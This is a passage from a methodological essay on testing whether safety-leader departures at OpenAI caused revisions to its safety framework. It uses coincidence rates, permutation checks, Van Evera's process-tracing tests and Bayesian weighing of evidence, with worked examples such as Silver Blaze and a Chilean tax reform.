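From both lists, the researcher can calculate two rates that *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (2020) defines. The *precursor coincidence rate* is the share of revisions that a departure preceded. The *trigger coincidence rate* is the share of departures that a revision followed. With the list of nine departures and a three-month window, OpenAI's precursor rate is one out of one, or 100%. Its trigger rate is one out of eight, excluding Heidecke's departure because its window was still open at the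 end of August 2026. The same record therefore gives a high rate or a low one, depending on whether the researcher starts from revisions or departures.

A low trigger rate counts against the general claim that losing a safety leader usually leads OpenAI to rewrite its framework within a few months. It doesn't refute the claim about Candela, because a departure might matter only when a revision is already under way, as one seems to have been in early 2025.

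### Clusters, flexible windows and selected cases

The formula assumes that departures are independent, and they aren't. Five of the nine fall between May and November 2024, and none fall between April and November 2025. One resignation can lead to another, and a reorganisation can remove several people at once. *CoinCalc* (2016), which describes software for comparing lists of events, uses the Poisson formula for events that are random, independent and sufficiently rare.

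Clustering can make the formula wrong in either direction. When departures bunch together, the periods after them overlap and cover less of the calendar, so a revision published at a random time is less likely to follow a departure than the formula predicts. But if a shake-up causes both departures and policy revisions, the revisions will tend to fall inside the clusters and follow departures more often than the formula predicts, even if no departure ever changes a policy.

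The summer of 2026 illustrates the problem, because turnover was high across OpenAI. Axios described the exits of the company's head of ethics, head of safety and chief futurist as part of a wider clear-out of executives before a planned stock market listing. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) lists departures in April, June, July and August, most of them unrelated to safety. Fortune (2026) found that of four senior women OpenAI had hired over about two years, only the chief financial officer was still in her original role.

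OpenAI's head of enterprise sales left in the same three-month window as Heidecke, the safety chief. That departure came in June 2026, about two months before the company announced that it would rewrite its framework, yet nobody suspects a connection. Other evidence is therefore needed to show that Heidecke's departure caused the rewrite.

A researcher can also overstate the evidence by choosing the window after seeing the dates. Candela's move and the new framework were about three weeks apart. By chance, a head of preparedness would leave within three weeks of a revision about 5% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 21. But this assumes that the causal claim implied a gap of no more than three weeks, and nobody had predicted that. Someone who would have been just as suspicious of a two-month gap has to spread the claim's probability over the longer period. If the claim allows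 any gap up to three months, the ratio drops back to about 5. The researcher should base the window on an estimate of how long it takes to redraft and approve a clause, and write it down before collecting dates.

The most serious problem is that people mostly hear about revisions that follow a departure, because those make the news and revisions that follow nothing in particular usually don't. Suppose that each of the twelve companies with a safety framework had revised it once and lost one safety leader a year. Even if departures had no effect, there would be a 95% chance that at least one revision came within three months after a departure, and the news coverage would go to that company.

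If a case is on the list only because a departure preceded the revision, it would show that sequence whatever caused the revision. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the timing adds no evidence. To avoid this, a researcher should start from all revisions and all departures, including negative cases, in which one happened without the other.

### Shifting the dates

A permutation check can account for clustering, but not for selection. It keeps the departures where they are, moves the revision to other dates, and counts how often the same coincidence appears. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) explains that shifting a whole series in time is a restricted kind of permutation test that preserves the dependence between neighbouring events. Here, that means clusters of departures stay clustered.

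For OpenAI, an analyst can arrange the 28 months from May 2024 to August 2026 in a circle, so that the first month follows the last. The analyst then places the revision in each month in turn and checks whether a departure occurred in that month or the two before it. With exact dates, a computer would try thousands of random shifts, but with months there are only 28 possible positions.

On the list of nine, 19 of the 28 positions (68%) have a departure in the window, so the real revision, which came the month after Candela's move, is quite ordinary. The count drops to 12 positions (43%) if only the heads of preparedness and safety systems are included, and to 6 (21%) if only the heads of preparedness are. Adding the four borderline events to the list of nine raised the formula's answer from 62% to 75%, but the count stays at 19. All four events fall in July and August 2026, and the windows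 they fall in already contained Heidecke's exit.

If the companion framework of May 2026 and the announcement of August 2026 are also included, the three dates should move together, keeping the gaps between them. Two of the three actual dates followed a departure within the window, and at least two do so in 22 of the 28 shifts.

With a single revision, no pattern of departures could have produced a result below 5%, the conventional threshold. Even if only one safety leader had left in the whole period, that departure would have filled three of the 28 positions, or 11%. More revisions would help, but the number needed depends on how often leaders leave. At a company that loses one leader a year, two revisions that each followed a departure within three months would bring the result just below 5%. At a company that loses four a year, it would take seven such revisions in a row.

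The check also assumes that turnover stays roughly steady, which is doubtful for a company that was growing fast and preparing to sell shares. A result of 68% isn't evidence that Candela's move had no effect, because the dates would look the same if the move did change the text.

### Publication dates and decision dates

All these calculations use public dates, but the decisions came earlier. Obsolete asked OpenAI for comment on the day the company released the 2025 framework, shortly before the release. The request may have affected the hour of publication, but OpenAI can't have written the document in response to it. A spokesperson said the Safety Advisory Group had by then been working under Agarwal for two months.

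The short gap makes it harder to argue that the departure changed the persuasion clause, even though it makes the sequence look suspicious. In about three weeks, someone would have had to reopen the clause, rewrite it, and get it approved by the advisory group and then by leadership. A company in a hurry could do that, but it seems more likely that the main choices were already in place when Candela moved, unless Candela had lost influence over the text well before then.

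Suppose leadership settled the clause in mid-February 2025. A three-month window would then run back to mid-November 2024. Candela's move would fall after the decision, and the nearest departure before it would be Weng's. The timing would then link the same published revision to Weng instead of Candela, or to nobody.

Departure dates are uncertain too, and not only in Candela's case. OpenAI reassigned Mądry without a public announcement, and Forlini notes that Bakalar also left without one. Vallone's exit became public before it happened. *OpenAI's Leadership Change Highlights Mental Health Challenges and User Trust* (2025) relays a 24 November report that she would leave at the end of the year. In each case, the decision to leave or to reassign someone must have come even earlier.

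News coverage can make events seem closer together than they were. Constantin relayed the report about the Preparedness team on 17 August 2026, and the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. But the team was reportedly dissolved at the end of July, and on 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached its critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI published no new text with the announcement, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

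The 30-day legal deadline for publishing a material change limits only the last part of the delay, so it doesn't show how long the drafting took. The deadline also may not apply to the Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets California's requirement.

A researcher can handle this uncertainty by giving each decision an earliest and a latest possible date, and claiming to know the order only when the ranges don't overlap. In the 2025 case they overlap, because neither decision has a known earliest date. The decision to move Candela came no later than about 24 March, and the final approval of the framework no later than 15 April. A dated draft or a record of the approval would narrow the range far more than another count of departures.

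## Four tests for a piece of evidence

Van Evera's four tests sort evidence by how much a researcher learns from finding it and how much from failing to find it. Suppose a researcher obtains a policy draft from the week a safety leader left. If the disputed clause is still in the draft, that does little to prove that the departure caused the clause's removal, but if the clause is already gone, that nearly rules out the departure as the cause. An email in which an executive wrote that the clause could go now that the leader had left would be strong evidence that the departure was the cause, but failing to find one would mean little because people seldom write such things down.

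In *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, Van Evera (1997) bases the tests on two properties of predictions. A prediction is certain if it must come true when the explanation is right, and unique if no other known explanation makes it. A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. A murderer must have been in the state on the day of the murder, so an accused person who was elsewhere is innocent. Having been in the state is only weak evidence of guilt, because nearly everyone there was innocent too. A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is almost surely guilty, but many murderers get rid of the gun before anyone sees them with it.

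A doubly decisive test has both properties, as when a bank's security camera records the robbers' faces. A straw-in-the-wind test has neither. For example, if Hitler ordered the Holocaust, a written order would probably exist. None does, yet historians agree he gave the order. Van Evera concedes that most predictions political scientists work with are straws in the wind.

Bennett and Collier later arranged the tests by two yes-or-no questions. Passing is necessary if the explanation can't survive without it, and sufficient if it is enough to accept the explanation. Collier combines the answers in a two-by-two table, which also covers the effect on rival explanations:

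| | Passing is not sufficient | Passing is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Passing is not necessary | Straw in the wind. Passing makes the explanation a little more plausible and slightly weakens its rivals. Failing does the reverse. | Smoking gun. Passing confirms the explanation and substantially weakens its rivals. Failing somewhat weakens it and somewhat strengthens them. |
| Passing is necessary | Hoop. Passing keeps the explanation in contention and somewhat weakens its rivals. Failing eliminates it and somewhat strengthens them. | Doubly decisive. Passing confirms the explanation and eliminates its rivals. Failing eliminates it and substantially strengthens them. |

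The table's entries about rival explanations assume that only one explanation can be true. In a 2019 addendum, Collier advised readers to combine the table with Zaks's work on rival explanations that can be true together.

### The murder in "Silver Blaze"

The last exercise in *Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) uses the Sherlock Holmes story with the silent dog. On the night a racehorse disappears, its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow that shatters his skull. Someone has also drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton. The main suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, a stranger who had been hanging around the stable seeking inside information about a race. The other possibilities are that Straker killed himself or that the horse killed him.

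Simpson carried a potential murder weapon, so he passes a hoop test and remains a suspect. In Collier's reading, he fails another because only someone in Straker's household could have put the opium in the curry. The suicide theory also fails a hoop test, since Straker couldn't have struck himself so hard.

The curry is also a smoking gun for the claim that the plot began in Straker's household, because ruling out an outsider leaves only the household. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, describes a hoop test for an explanation as a smoking-gun test for its denial.

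Other clues are weaker. A bill in Straker's pocket for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about is a straw in the wind, suggesting another woman, money trouble and a motive for making the horse lose. He also had a surgical knife with him. The knife is a smoking gun for the claim that he meant to injure the horse if it would be extraordinary for a trainer to carry one, but only another straw in the wind if it would be merely odd. Collier leaves both readings open because the choice depends on what the investigator already knows about trainers and knives.

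Collier combines the clues to get a doubly decisive result, which no single clue in the story gives. The hoop tests rule out Simpson and Straker, which leaves the horse. The weaker clues explain why the horse kicked. Straker had led it out at night to injure it, and the candle and the prick of the knife frightened it.

The curry shows who drugged the boy, but it clears Simpson of murder only if the same person killed Straker. Simpson could have come across Straker outside and hit him. A researcher can make the same mistake when studying a change to a safety framework. Proof that a product team proposed deleting a clause may make the departure seem irrelevant, but the departure may be the reason nobody stopped the proposal.

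Another exercise concerns the 2000 US presidential election. The economist John Lott argued that George W. Bush lost at least 10,000 votes in western Florida because television networks called the state for Al Gore before the polls there had closed. This can be true only if at least 10,000 people who would have voted for Bush were still planning to vote when the call came. That is a hoop test, which a researcher can apply by counting. Henry Brady examined the evidence and concluded that the call had almost no effect.

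### Testing a departure claim

The claim tested here is the strongest of the five earlier claims, that the clause would still be in the framework if the safety leader had stayed. The evidence in this table is invented.

| Test | Evidence to look for | If it turns up | If a thorough search shows otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Internal drafts still contained the clause when the leader left | The claim survives | The claim is very probably false |
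| Hoop | The leader had some say over the clause | The claim survives | The claim is false |
| Smoking gun | A message from the time in which an executive writes that the clause can go now that the leader has gone | The claim is very probably true | Little changes |
| Straw in the wind | A farewell post in which the leader complains about the company's priorities | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely |
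| Doubly decisive | Full minutes in which the leader blocks the change, and the committee approves it after the exit because the objection has gone | The claim is true, and leadership would not have overruled the leader | The claim is false |

The guidance site BetterEvaluation gives the order of events as an example of a hoop test. The drafts provide a better test than the public dates because they show what the company had already decided when the leader left.

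Even the drafts need careful interpretation, because a clause can disappear from one draft and return in the next, and a leader who was fighting to restore it might have succeeded by staying. Final approval of the change before the leader left would be stronger evidence against the claim than an early draft without the clause. If a leader lost access to the drafts in January but resigned in March, a February draft without the clause wouldn't count against the claim.

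Whether a message is a smoking gun depends on its wording and its author. "Now that she's gone, we can drop the section on persuasion" implies that she had been preventing it. Anyone might ask "Now that she's gone, who owns the section on persuasion?" after a colleague leaves, whatever happens to the section next. The first message would be weaker evidence if it came from someone who had no part in the decision and might only be guessing why it happened.

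A farewell post is weak evidence because many explanations predict it. A leader might complain about priorities after losing an argument over the revision, after a reorganisation that also led to the revision, or after an unrelated dispute about computing resources. Leike's complaint that safety had taken a backseat to products fits all three. A post that named the clause would be more useful, since it would at least show that the leader cared about it.

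Some of the best evidence could come from people who disliked the leader's influence. In the exercise on Nina Tannenwald's study of the nuclear taboo, Collier asks students whether statements by policymakers who objected to the taboo make the argument more plausible. Someone who complains about a constraint has probably run into it. If a product manager wrote in January that the head of safety had refused yet again to drop a test, that would be good evidence of an obstacle, though it wouldn't show that the obstacle would have lasted.

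The minutes come closest to settling the question, but only if they are complete and give reasons for decisions. Suppose they show that the leader blocked the change in January and that the committee approved it in April, a month after the leader left. A competitor might have released a rival model in March, and the company might then have overruled the leader even if they had stayed. A recorded reason for the approval would address that objection. Competition could still be why the company wanted the change, but that is compatible with the claim that the departure caused it. The test isn't perfectly certain either, because the leader might have blocked the change in a private conversation with the chief executive that no minutes mention.

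Researchers can also look for effects outside the main chain of events, which Collier calls auxiliary outcomes. In "Silver Blaze", some sheep near the stable have gone lame. Their lameness played no part in Straker's death, but it suggests that he had been practising on them with the knife. If a safety leader had been holding back several changes, then changes besides the policy change should also have gone through after the leader left, such as a shorter testing period or the launch of a product the leader had delayed. Evidence of these changes would be a straw in the wind, because a general shift in the company's priorities would have the same effects.

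### What makes a test hard to pass

Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. A hoop test is harder when the condition it requires is rare, and an explanation that passes a hard one gains real support. In the standard table, passing any hoop test shows little more than that the explanation has not been ruled out.

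Mahoney's example is a claim by Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen that women have relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If they do, Kerala should have relatively high rates of female literacy and survival. It does, and this is good evidence for the claim because such rates were unusual for an Indian state and would not have supported it if every state had them.

For a departure claim, "the leader worked at the company while others were drafting the revision" is a very large hoop, so it is easy to pass. "The clause was still in the draft two weeks before publication" is much smaller and harder to pass, because by then a company has usually made most of its deletions. But Mahoney's measure applies to one explanation at a time, and a rival explanation may require the same rare condition. If a competitor's sudden release caused the deletion, the clause would also have survived until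 late, so the draft would support both explanations over one in which the company had planned the deletion for months.

Demanding more makes a hoop test harder to pass, so passing it means more. For example, a leader is less likely to have won an earlier dispute over this clause than to have had some say over it. But the claim doesn't strictly require an earlier dispute, since colleagues may have avoided one they expected to lose. Failing the stricter test would therefore weaken the claim without eliminating it.

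Passing a smoking-gun test is strong evidence for a hypothesis in any case, but Mahoney points out that failing one matters more when the evidence sought is common. Drèze and Sen considered whether people in Kerala ate relatively few calories. Widespread severe undernutrition would have proved that they did, and it was common in India and other poor countries. Kerala had comparatively little, which counted heavily against the idea. If severe undernutrition had been rare everywhere, finding little of it in Kerala would have meant much less.

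The same reasoning applies to the executive's message. A researcher who fails to find it learns almost nothing if people at the company settle policy by word of mouth, but learns a good deal after reading the whole of a shared channel where the drafters discuss every deletion and name whoever objected.

Mahoney also gives tests for the causal connection itself, which use a step between the cause and the outcome. To say that the clause would have stood without the departure is to say that the departure was necessary for its removal. Suppose that under the company's rules, no clause can go without leadership's approval. Then:

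- If the departure was necessary for the approval, and the approval was necessary for the removal, the departure was necessary for the removal. This is a smoking-gun test.
- If the approval was enough to bring about the removal, and the departure was necessary for the removal, the departure must also have been necessary for the approval. This is a hoop test.

Mahoney says the hoop test is harder to pass when the step is nearly essential to the outcome as well as sufficient for it. Leadership's approval comes about as close to meeting both conditions as any step in a company does, unless the board steps in. The claim that the departure caused the policy change is therefore true if leadership wouldn't have approved the change had the safety leader stayed, and false if it would have.

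This replaces one question about what would have happened with an easier one, because the new question concerns one decision by a few people at a particular time, and they may have discussed it in writing. Mahoney similarly argues that the connection between steps is often obvious when they are close together in time.

Each test also relies on a generalisation from outside the case, and the result is only as good as that generalisation. Researchers know few reliable regularities about how AI companies revise safety frameworks, but Mahoney thinks platitudes will often do because they are almost always true. For example, the fact that people can't edit a document they can no longer open, combined with a dated access log, could eliminate an explanation.

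### How researchers misuse the tests

People often mistake a passed hoop test for proof. An article might establish that the leader had a say over the clause, that the clause was in the draft on the leader's last day, and that it was missing from the published version. All three facts would also hold if leadership had decided to drop the clause whatever the leader thought. Mahoney allows that passing several difficult hoop tests can come close to a smoking gun. Passing several easy ones doesn't come close, because most rival explanations pass them too.

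Another mistake is to call a vivid quotation a smoking gun when other explanations also predict it. Van Evera's example is a meeting between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders on 8 December 1912. Some treated the bellicose talk there as a smoking gun for the theory that Germany's elite was plotting a major war. Critics replied that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he didn't mean, so he might well have talked that way without any plot. Similarly, an executive who writes "finally, no more lectures from the safety team" after a safety leader leaves may have been just as willing to overrule that leader before the exit. A researcher can check by asking whether each rival explanation would have produced the same words.

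Researchers also disagree about how to interpret missing evidence. Some historians believe that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. Others reject this because no diary, private letter or official archive mentions a conspiracy. Believers answer that good conspirators leave no records. Van Evera observes that the two sides agree about the evidence but differ over how certain it is that a conspiracy would have left records. Executives at an AI company may also avoid writing down a reason that would look bad in court, so the absence of messages mentioning that reason is weaker evidence against it.

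But the historians of 1898 had at least searched the archives. Someone who has read only an AI company's public documents could not have found the executive's message, so the test has no result yet and shouldn't count for or against the claim.

The last mistake is to treat the four types as sharply separate. Van Evera wrote from the start that certainty and uniqueness are matters of degree, and Collier calls the table a useful heuristic that nobody should apply rigidly. Hardly any email or memo meets the strict standards that Humphreys and Jacobs spell out in the supplementary materials to *Mixing Methods*. Under those standards, the evidence in a hoop test would be certain to appear if the explanation were true, and the evidence in a smoking-gun test could never appear if the explanation were false.

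Bennett has withdrawn the words "necessary" and "sufficient" from his earlier account, calling them misleading. He argues that no test can make an explanation certain or impossible, because another explanation may fit the evidence better, some evidence is always unavailable, and researchers can misread what they have. *A Set Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing* therefore treats the four types of test as zones in a continuous space. The executive's message could lie almost anywhere in that space, depending on its date, its wording and how much its author knew.

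The labels are still useful because a researcher who applies one makes a claim that others can challenge. Calling a message a smoking gun means claiming that rival explanations would be very unlikely to produce it, and a critic can reply by naming one that would. But the labels don't provide a way to combine mixed results. Bennett points out that evidence consistent with an explanation can even count against it, if the evidence is more likely under a rival. Suppose a company loosened five unrelated policies in the week it dropped the safety clause. This is consistent with the idea that the departure removed an obstacle, but it fits a general change of priorities much better.

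Straws in the wind are weak evidence individually, but several that point the same way can make a strong case, as circumstantial evidence sometimes does in court, if they are independent. Three news stories about a leader's frustration count as only one piece of evidence if they all quote the same former colleague, rather than three people who saw different meetings.

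## Weighing all the evidence with Bayes' rule

Evidence about a single revision often supports conflicting explanations. The timing may slightly favour the departure as the cause, an old draft may count heavily against it, and the company may have attributed the revision to its competitors. Bayes' rule combines such findings into a probability for each explanation, provided the researcher can estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true.

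### Deriving the rule

Write P(H) for the probability of an explanation H before the researcher sees some evidence E, P(E | H) for the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(H | E) for the probability of H once the evidence is in. There are two ways to calculate the chance that H is true and E turns up:

P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E | H) = P(E) × P(H | E)

Dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' rule:

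P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(E) is awkward to estimate because it is the chance of the evidence under all the explanations taken together. It disappears if we write the same equation for a rival explanation R and divide one equation by the other:

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)]

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For example, a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. At a company that loses four safety leaders a year, the likelihood ratio for the timing is 1/0.63. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.397, or a 28% chance.

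Van Evera's four tests correspond to different pairs of likelihoods. The numbers here are invented:

| Test | P(E \| H) | P(E \| R) | Ratio if the evidence turns up | Ratio if it doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.98 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.005 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.98 | 0.01 | 98 | 0.02 |
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

The last column applies only if the search was thorough enough to find the evidence if it exists. If an outsider has only one chance in ten of seeing a given draft, the hoop test's likelihoods fall to 0.098 and 0.05. Finding the draft still gives a ratio of 2, but failing to find it gives 0.95 instead of 0.04, so the failure barely weakens an explanation that it would otherwise have nearly ruled out.

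### Fairfield and Charman's procedure

Fairfield and Charman drop the names of the tests because evidence can have any likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule treats all ratios alike. Their procedure starts with a list of explanations, exactly one of which is true. How strongly the evidence supports one explanation depends on which rivals are on the list. In their example, suspect A's glove is found at a murder scene. The glove is much stronger evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger to A than if the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it.

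The researcher then gives each explanation a prior, its probability before considering the evidence. Fairfield and Charman think the ideal is to start from complete ignorance and add everything already known one fact at a time, but they admit this is impractical. A researcher can instead use equal priors, choose unequal ones and defend them, or repeat the analysis with several sets. Another option is to publish only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. This last option seems best for studies of safety frameworks, because readers start with very different opinions of AI companies.

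Next, the researcher estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true, and repeats this for every explanation. When the evidence is a statement, the researcher estimates how likely the source would be to make it, since a company might blame competitors whether or not they were the reason.

Fairfield and Charman express the likelihood ratios in decibels, the unit for the loudness of sound:

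weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀ [P(E | H) / P(E | R)]

A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 is 30, and a ratio of 1/10 is −10. Using decibels lets us add weights instead of multiplying ratios. They argue that the scale also suits human judgement, because people perceive loudness and brightness roughly logarithmically and are bad at comparing very small probabilities. The statistician I. J. Good thought one decibel, a move from even odds to about 5 to 4, was the smallest change in belief anyone could reliably distinguish.

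They suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive, which is the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. The doubly decisive test in the table above reaches only 20. Bennett once illustrated a smoking gun with likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.05, a ratio of 4, or about 6 decibels. A researcher who calls an executive's email a smoking gun should therefore state the likelihood ratio they have in mind.

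### The Chilean tax reform

Fairfield had studied how Chile abolished a tax subsidy for shareholders in 2005. During that year's presidential campaign, the right-wing candidate, Joaquín Lavín, blamed the government for the country's inequality. President Ricardo Lagos responded by challenging the right-wing opposition to help abolish the subsidy, which benefited the richest 0.5%. The opposition agreed, and Fairfield argued that it did so because, after the challenge, refusing would lose it votes. The original article had an appendix that used Van Evera's tests, and Fairfield and Charman replaced those tests with explicit probabilities.

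They compared Fairfield's explanation with three others. Chile's stable institutions might have encouraged the parties to agree, the right might have followed the median voter's interests, or its wealthy supporters might have stopped caring about a subsidy that fewer of their shares qualified for. The table gives the weight of each piece of evidence in favour of Fairfield's explanation, in decibels.

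| Evidence | Against institutions | Against supporters' interests | Against the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier governments had dropped the idea because the right resisted | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Lagos and a finance official credited the challenge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Talks with business about the subsidy had failed after 2001 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| An adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
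| A right-leaning newspaper reported that Lavín's advisers saw a trap | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A right-wing deputy said the party gave in to protect its candidate | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Total | 156 | 133 | 115 |

The deputy's remark was improbable even if Fairfield was right, since politicians seldom admit that an opponent cornered them. Fairfield and Charman put its likelihood at 5% in that case and 0.005% if institutions were the real reason, so it was still strong evidence for Fairfield's explanation.

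The original appendix had treated the statements by Lagos and the finance official as strong support and the earlier failures to abolish the subsidy as weak support. Comparing the explanation with specific rivals reversed that order. The statements became weaker evidence because a government has reason to boast of a clever challenge even if it made no difference. The earlier failures became stronger evidence because institutions that had been in place for years can't easily explain why the right resisted until 2005.

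Fairfield and Charman also started from a sceptic's prior probability of about three in a million for Fairfield's explanation. The probability rose to 97% after four pieces of evidence and to near certainty after six. Even when they made most of the likelihood ratios ten times smaller, a sceptic would have needed prior odds of more than a million to one against the explanation to end up undecided.

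These totals are too large to take literally. A weight of 115 decibels means odds of more than 300 billion to one, and the chance that the real explanation was missing from the list of four is surely greater than one in 300 billion. Fairfield and Charman assumed that exactly one of the four was true, though they acknowledge that a mixture is possible, in which the challenge worked partly because the right's supporters had less to lose.

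To check their estimates for consistency, they went through the evidence again in a different order, which shouldn't affect the answer. For some explanations, the combined likelihoods differed from the first attempt by several orders of magnitude. They then adjusted both sets of numbers until the results matched. The check is less reassuring than it first appears, because the adjusted numbers are still guesses and could be wrong even though they agree.

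### Three explanations for an invented revision

Suppose a company drops a safety clause within three months of a safety leader's exit. The researcher considers three explanations, worded so that only one can be true:

- **Departure.** The leader had been protecting the clause, and it would have stood had they stayed. Competition may have given others a motive to remove it.
- **Common cause.** Executives decided to shrink safety work, and that decision produced both the exit and the new clause.
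- **Outside pressure.** Competition persuaded leadership to change the clause, and leadership would have overruled the leader.

The researcher gives each a prior of one third and has three pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Departure | Common cause | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety leader left in the three months before the revision | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| A draft with the new clause predates the exit | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
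| The company's statement blames rivals | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.025 | 0.216 | 0.252 |
| Probability after the evidence | 5% | 44% | 51% |

If outside pressure caused the revision, the leader's exit was a coincidence, and its probability is 0.63, the base rate at a company that loses four leaders a year. If the company had decided to shrink safety work, that decision would usually, but not always, have led the leader to leave before the new policy came out, so the probability of the exit is 0.9.

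The draft fits the departure explanation poorly because it was written before the leader left. If the leader was protecting the clause, colleagues might still have drafted its replacement while the leader was blocking them, but the researcher thinks this unlikely. If outside pressure caused the change, the exit had no bearing on the drafting, so the new clause could as easily have been drafted before the exit as after. If a common cause led to both the exit and the change, executives might have drafted the policy first or moved the leader first.

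The statement is only weak evidence that competitors caused the policy change. A company has reason to blame competitors whatever the cause, though it is more likely to do so when they were the cause.

The researcher multiplies the numbers in each column, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.493, to get the probabilities. The priors are equal, so they cancel out. In decibels, the timing favours the departure over outside pressure by 2, the draft counts against the departure by 10, and the statement counts against it by another 2, for a total of −10.

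The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Departure | Common cause | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 44% | 51% |
| Priors of 60%, 20% and 20% | 14% | 40% | 46% |
| Priors of 80%, 10% and 10% | 30% | 32% | 38% |
| The draft has a likelihood of 0.2 under the departure | 18% | 38% | 44% |
| The researcher has no evidence about drafts | 32% | 35% | 33% |
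| A thorough search shows that no such draft exists | 45% | 31% | 24% |

Apart from the draft, the evidence leaves the three explanations about as likely as they were at the start. Once the draft is included, someone would have to start out about 90% sure that the departure caused the policy change to end up at 50%. The researcher should therefore check the draft's date next, and whether it was a serious proposal or someone's rejected idea.

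The evidence barely separates the common cause from outside pressure, with less than one decibel between them. More information about the leader's views wouldn't help distinguish them, but a memo with plans for both the exit and the new clause would. If such a memo had a 30% chance of turning up under the common cause and a 1% chance under each of the other explanations, finding it would raise the probability of the common cause from 44% to 96%.

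### Evidence that depends on earlier evidence

Multiplying down the columns is correct only if each likelihood takes account of the evidence above it. For two pieces of evidence, the rule is:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁)

Suppose the company publishes its statement about rivals and four newspapers repeat it. Once the company has made the statement, newspapers will probably repeat it whatever caused the revision. The four articles therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the probability of outside pressure should stay at 51%. Counting the statement five times would wrongly raise it to 78%.

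Two pieces of evidence can be dependent even when neither influenced the other. Fairfield and Charman imagine an interview in December 2005 in which an informant tells the same story as a newspaper article published that May. The interview can't have affected the article, but someone who has heard the interview will be less surprised to find the article, because the informant may have read it. The article therefore adds less than it would have on its own.

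In a subtler example from the invented case, the right likelihood for the draft depends on how long before publication the leader left, which is part of the evidence about timing. Suppose outside pressure caused the revision. The new clause would almost certainly have been in a draft before the exit if the leader left a week before publication, but it might not have been if the leader left three months before.

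Fairfield and Charman advise combining pieces of evidence that would be right or wrong together, as they did with the statements by Lagos and the finance official, who had probably discussed the reform and arrived at a shared account. The same advice applies to statements from two former members of a safety team who have been talking since they left. Repeating the calculation with the evidence in another order is also useful, since a different answer means that at least one likelihood is wrong.

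### Asking a second person

A researcher working alone can adjust likelihoods, even unconsciously, until their favoured explanation comes out as the most probable. One remedy is for a second person to fill in the table without seeing the first person's numbers.

Suppose the second person puts the likelihood of the draft at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 under the three hypotheses and agrees with the first person about everything else. The probability that the departure caused the change is then 26% instead of 5%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the likelihood of such a draft if the leader was protecting the clause. Changing only that number from 0.05 to 0.3 raises the first person's answer to 24%.

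The two can then discuss their reasons. The second person may have worked at a company where staff routinely circulated proposals that the head of safety had already refused. They can ask former employees whether this company did the same. If neither person can give a reason, the 0.05 was a guess, and they should report a range of about 5% to 26%. Both still rank the departure last among the explanations, and that ranking is safer to rely on than either percentage. Their agreement would have been weaker evidence if they had formed their views from the same news coverage.

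Fairfield and Charman think one of the most valuable uses of explicit probabilities is finding the source of a disagreement. They expect little benefit when the evidence is overwhelming or very weak, because readers can see that without numbers. When the evidence is mixed, the calculation helps a researcher keep track of it, but small changes in arbitrary numbers may change the result.

### Zaks's objections and the murder in Echo Park

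Zaks argued in 2020 that advocates of this method had given too little guidance on how to use it and too little warning of how it fails. One objection is that the method requires mutually exclusive explanations. Researchers often want to show that a neglected cause mattered too, without denying that others did. To do so, they have to specify how the causes combined before doing the research that might reveal how they did. If they later think of another combination, they have to reassess the evidence.

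The work also grows quickly, since six pieces of evidence and four explanations require 24 likelihoods, each with its own justification. Fairfield and Charman's appendix on the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, even though the article also covered three other cases. They report that a day or two of intensive teaching isn't enough to learn the method, and that students' reasoning may get worse before it gets better.

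Putting numbers on these probabilities can also give false precision. In physics, a theory and a description of the instrument can determine how probable a measurement is, but nothing comparable determines the chance that a company would blame its rivals. Writing 0.6 instead of "fairly likely" may hide the vagueness, and multiplying several vague numbers produces a result that looks exact. Fairfield and Charman share this concern, and they point out that replacing each number with a range doesn't solve the problem, because the ends of the range are arbitrary too.

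In a 2021 reply, Bennett and colleagues advised rewording rival hypotheses until they exclude one another. They illustrated this with a murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. The hypotheses are that Adam acted alone, that Bertrand acted alone, or that Bertrand lured the victim to where Adam was waiting.

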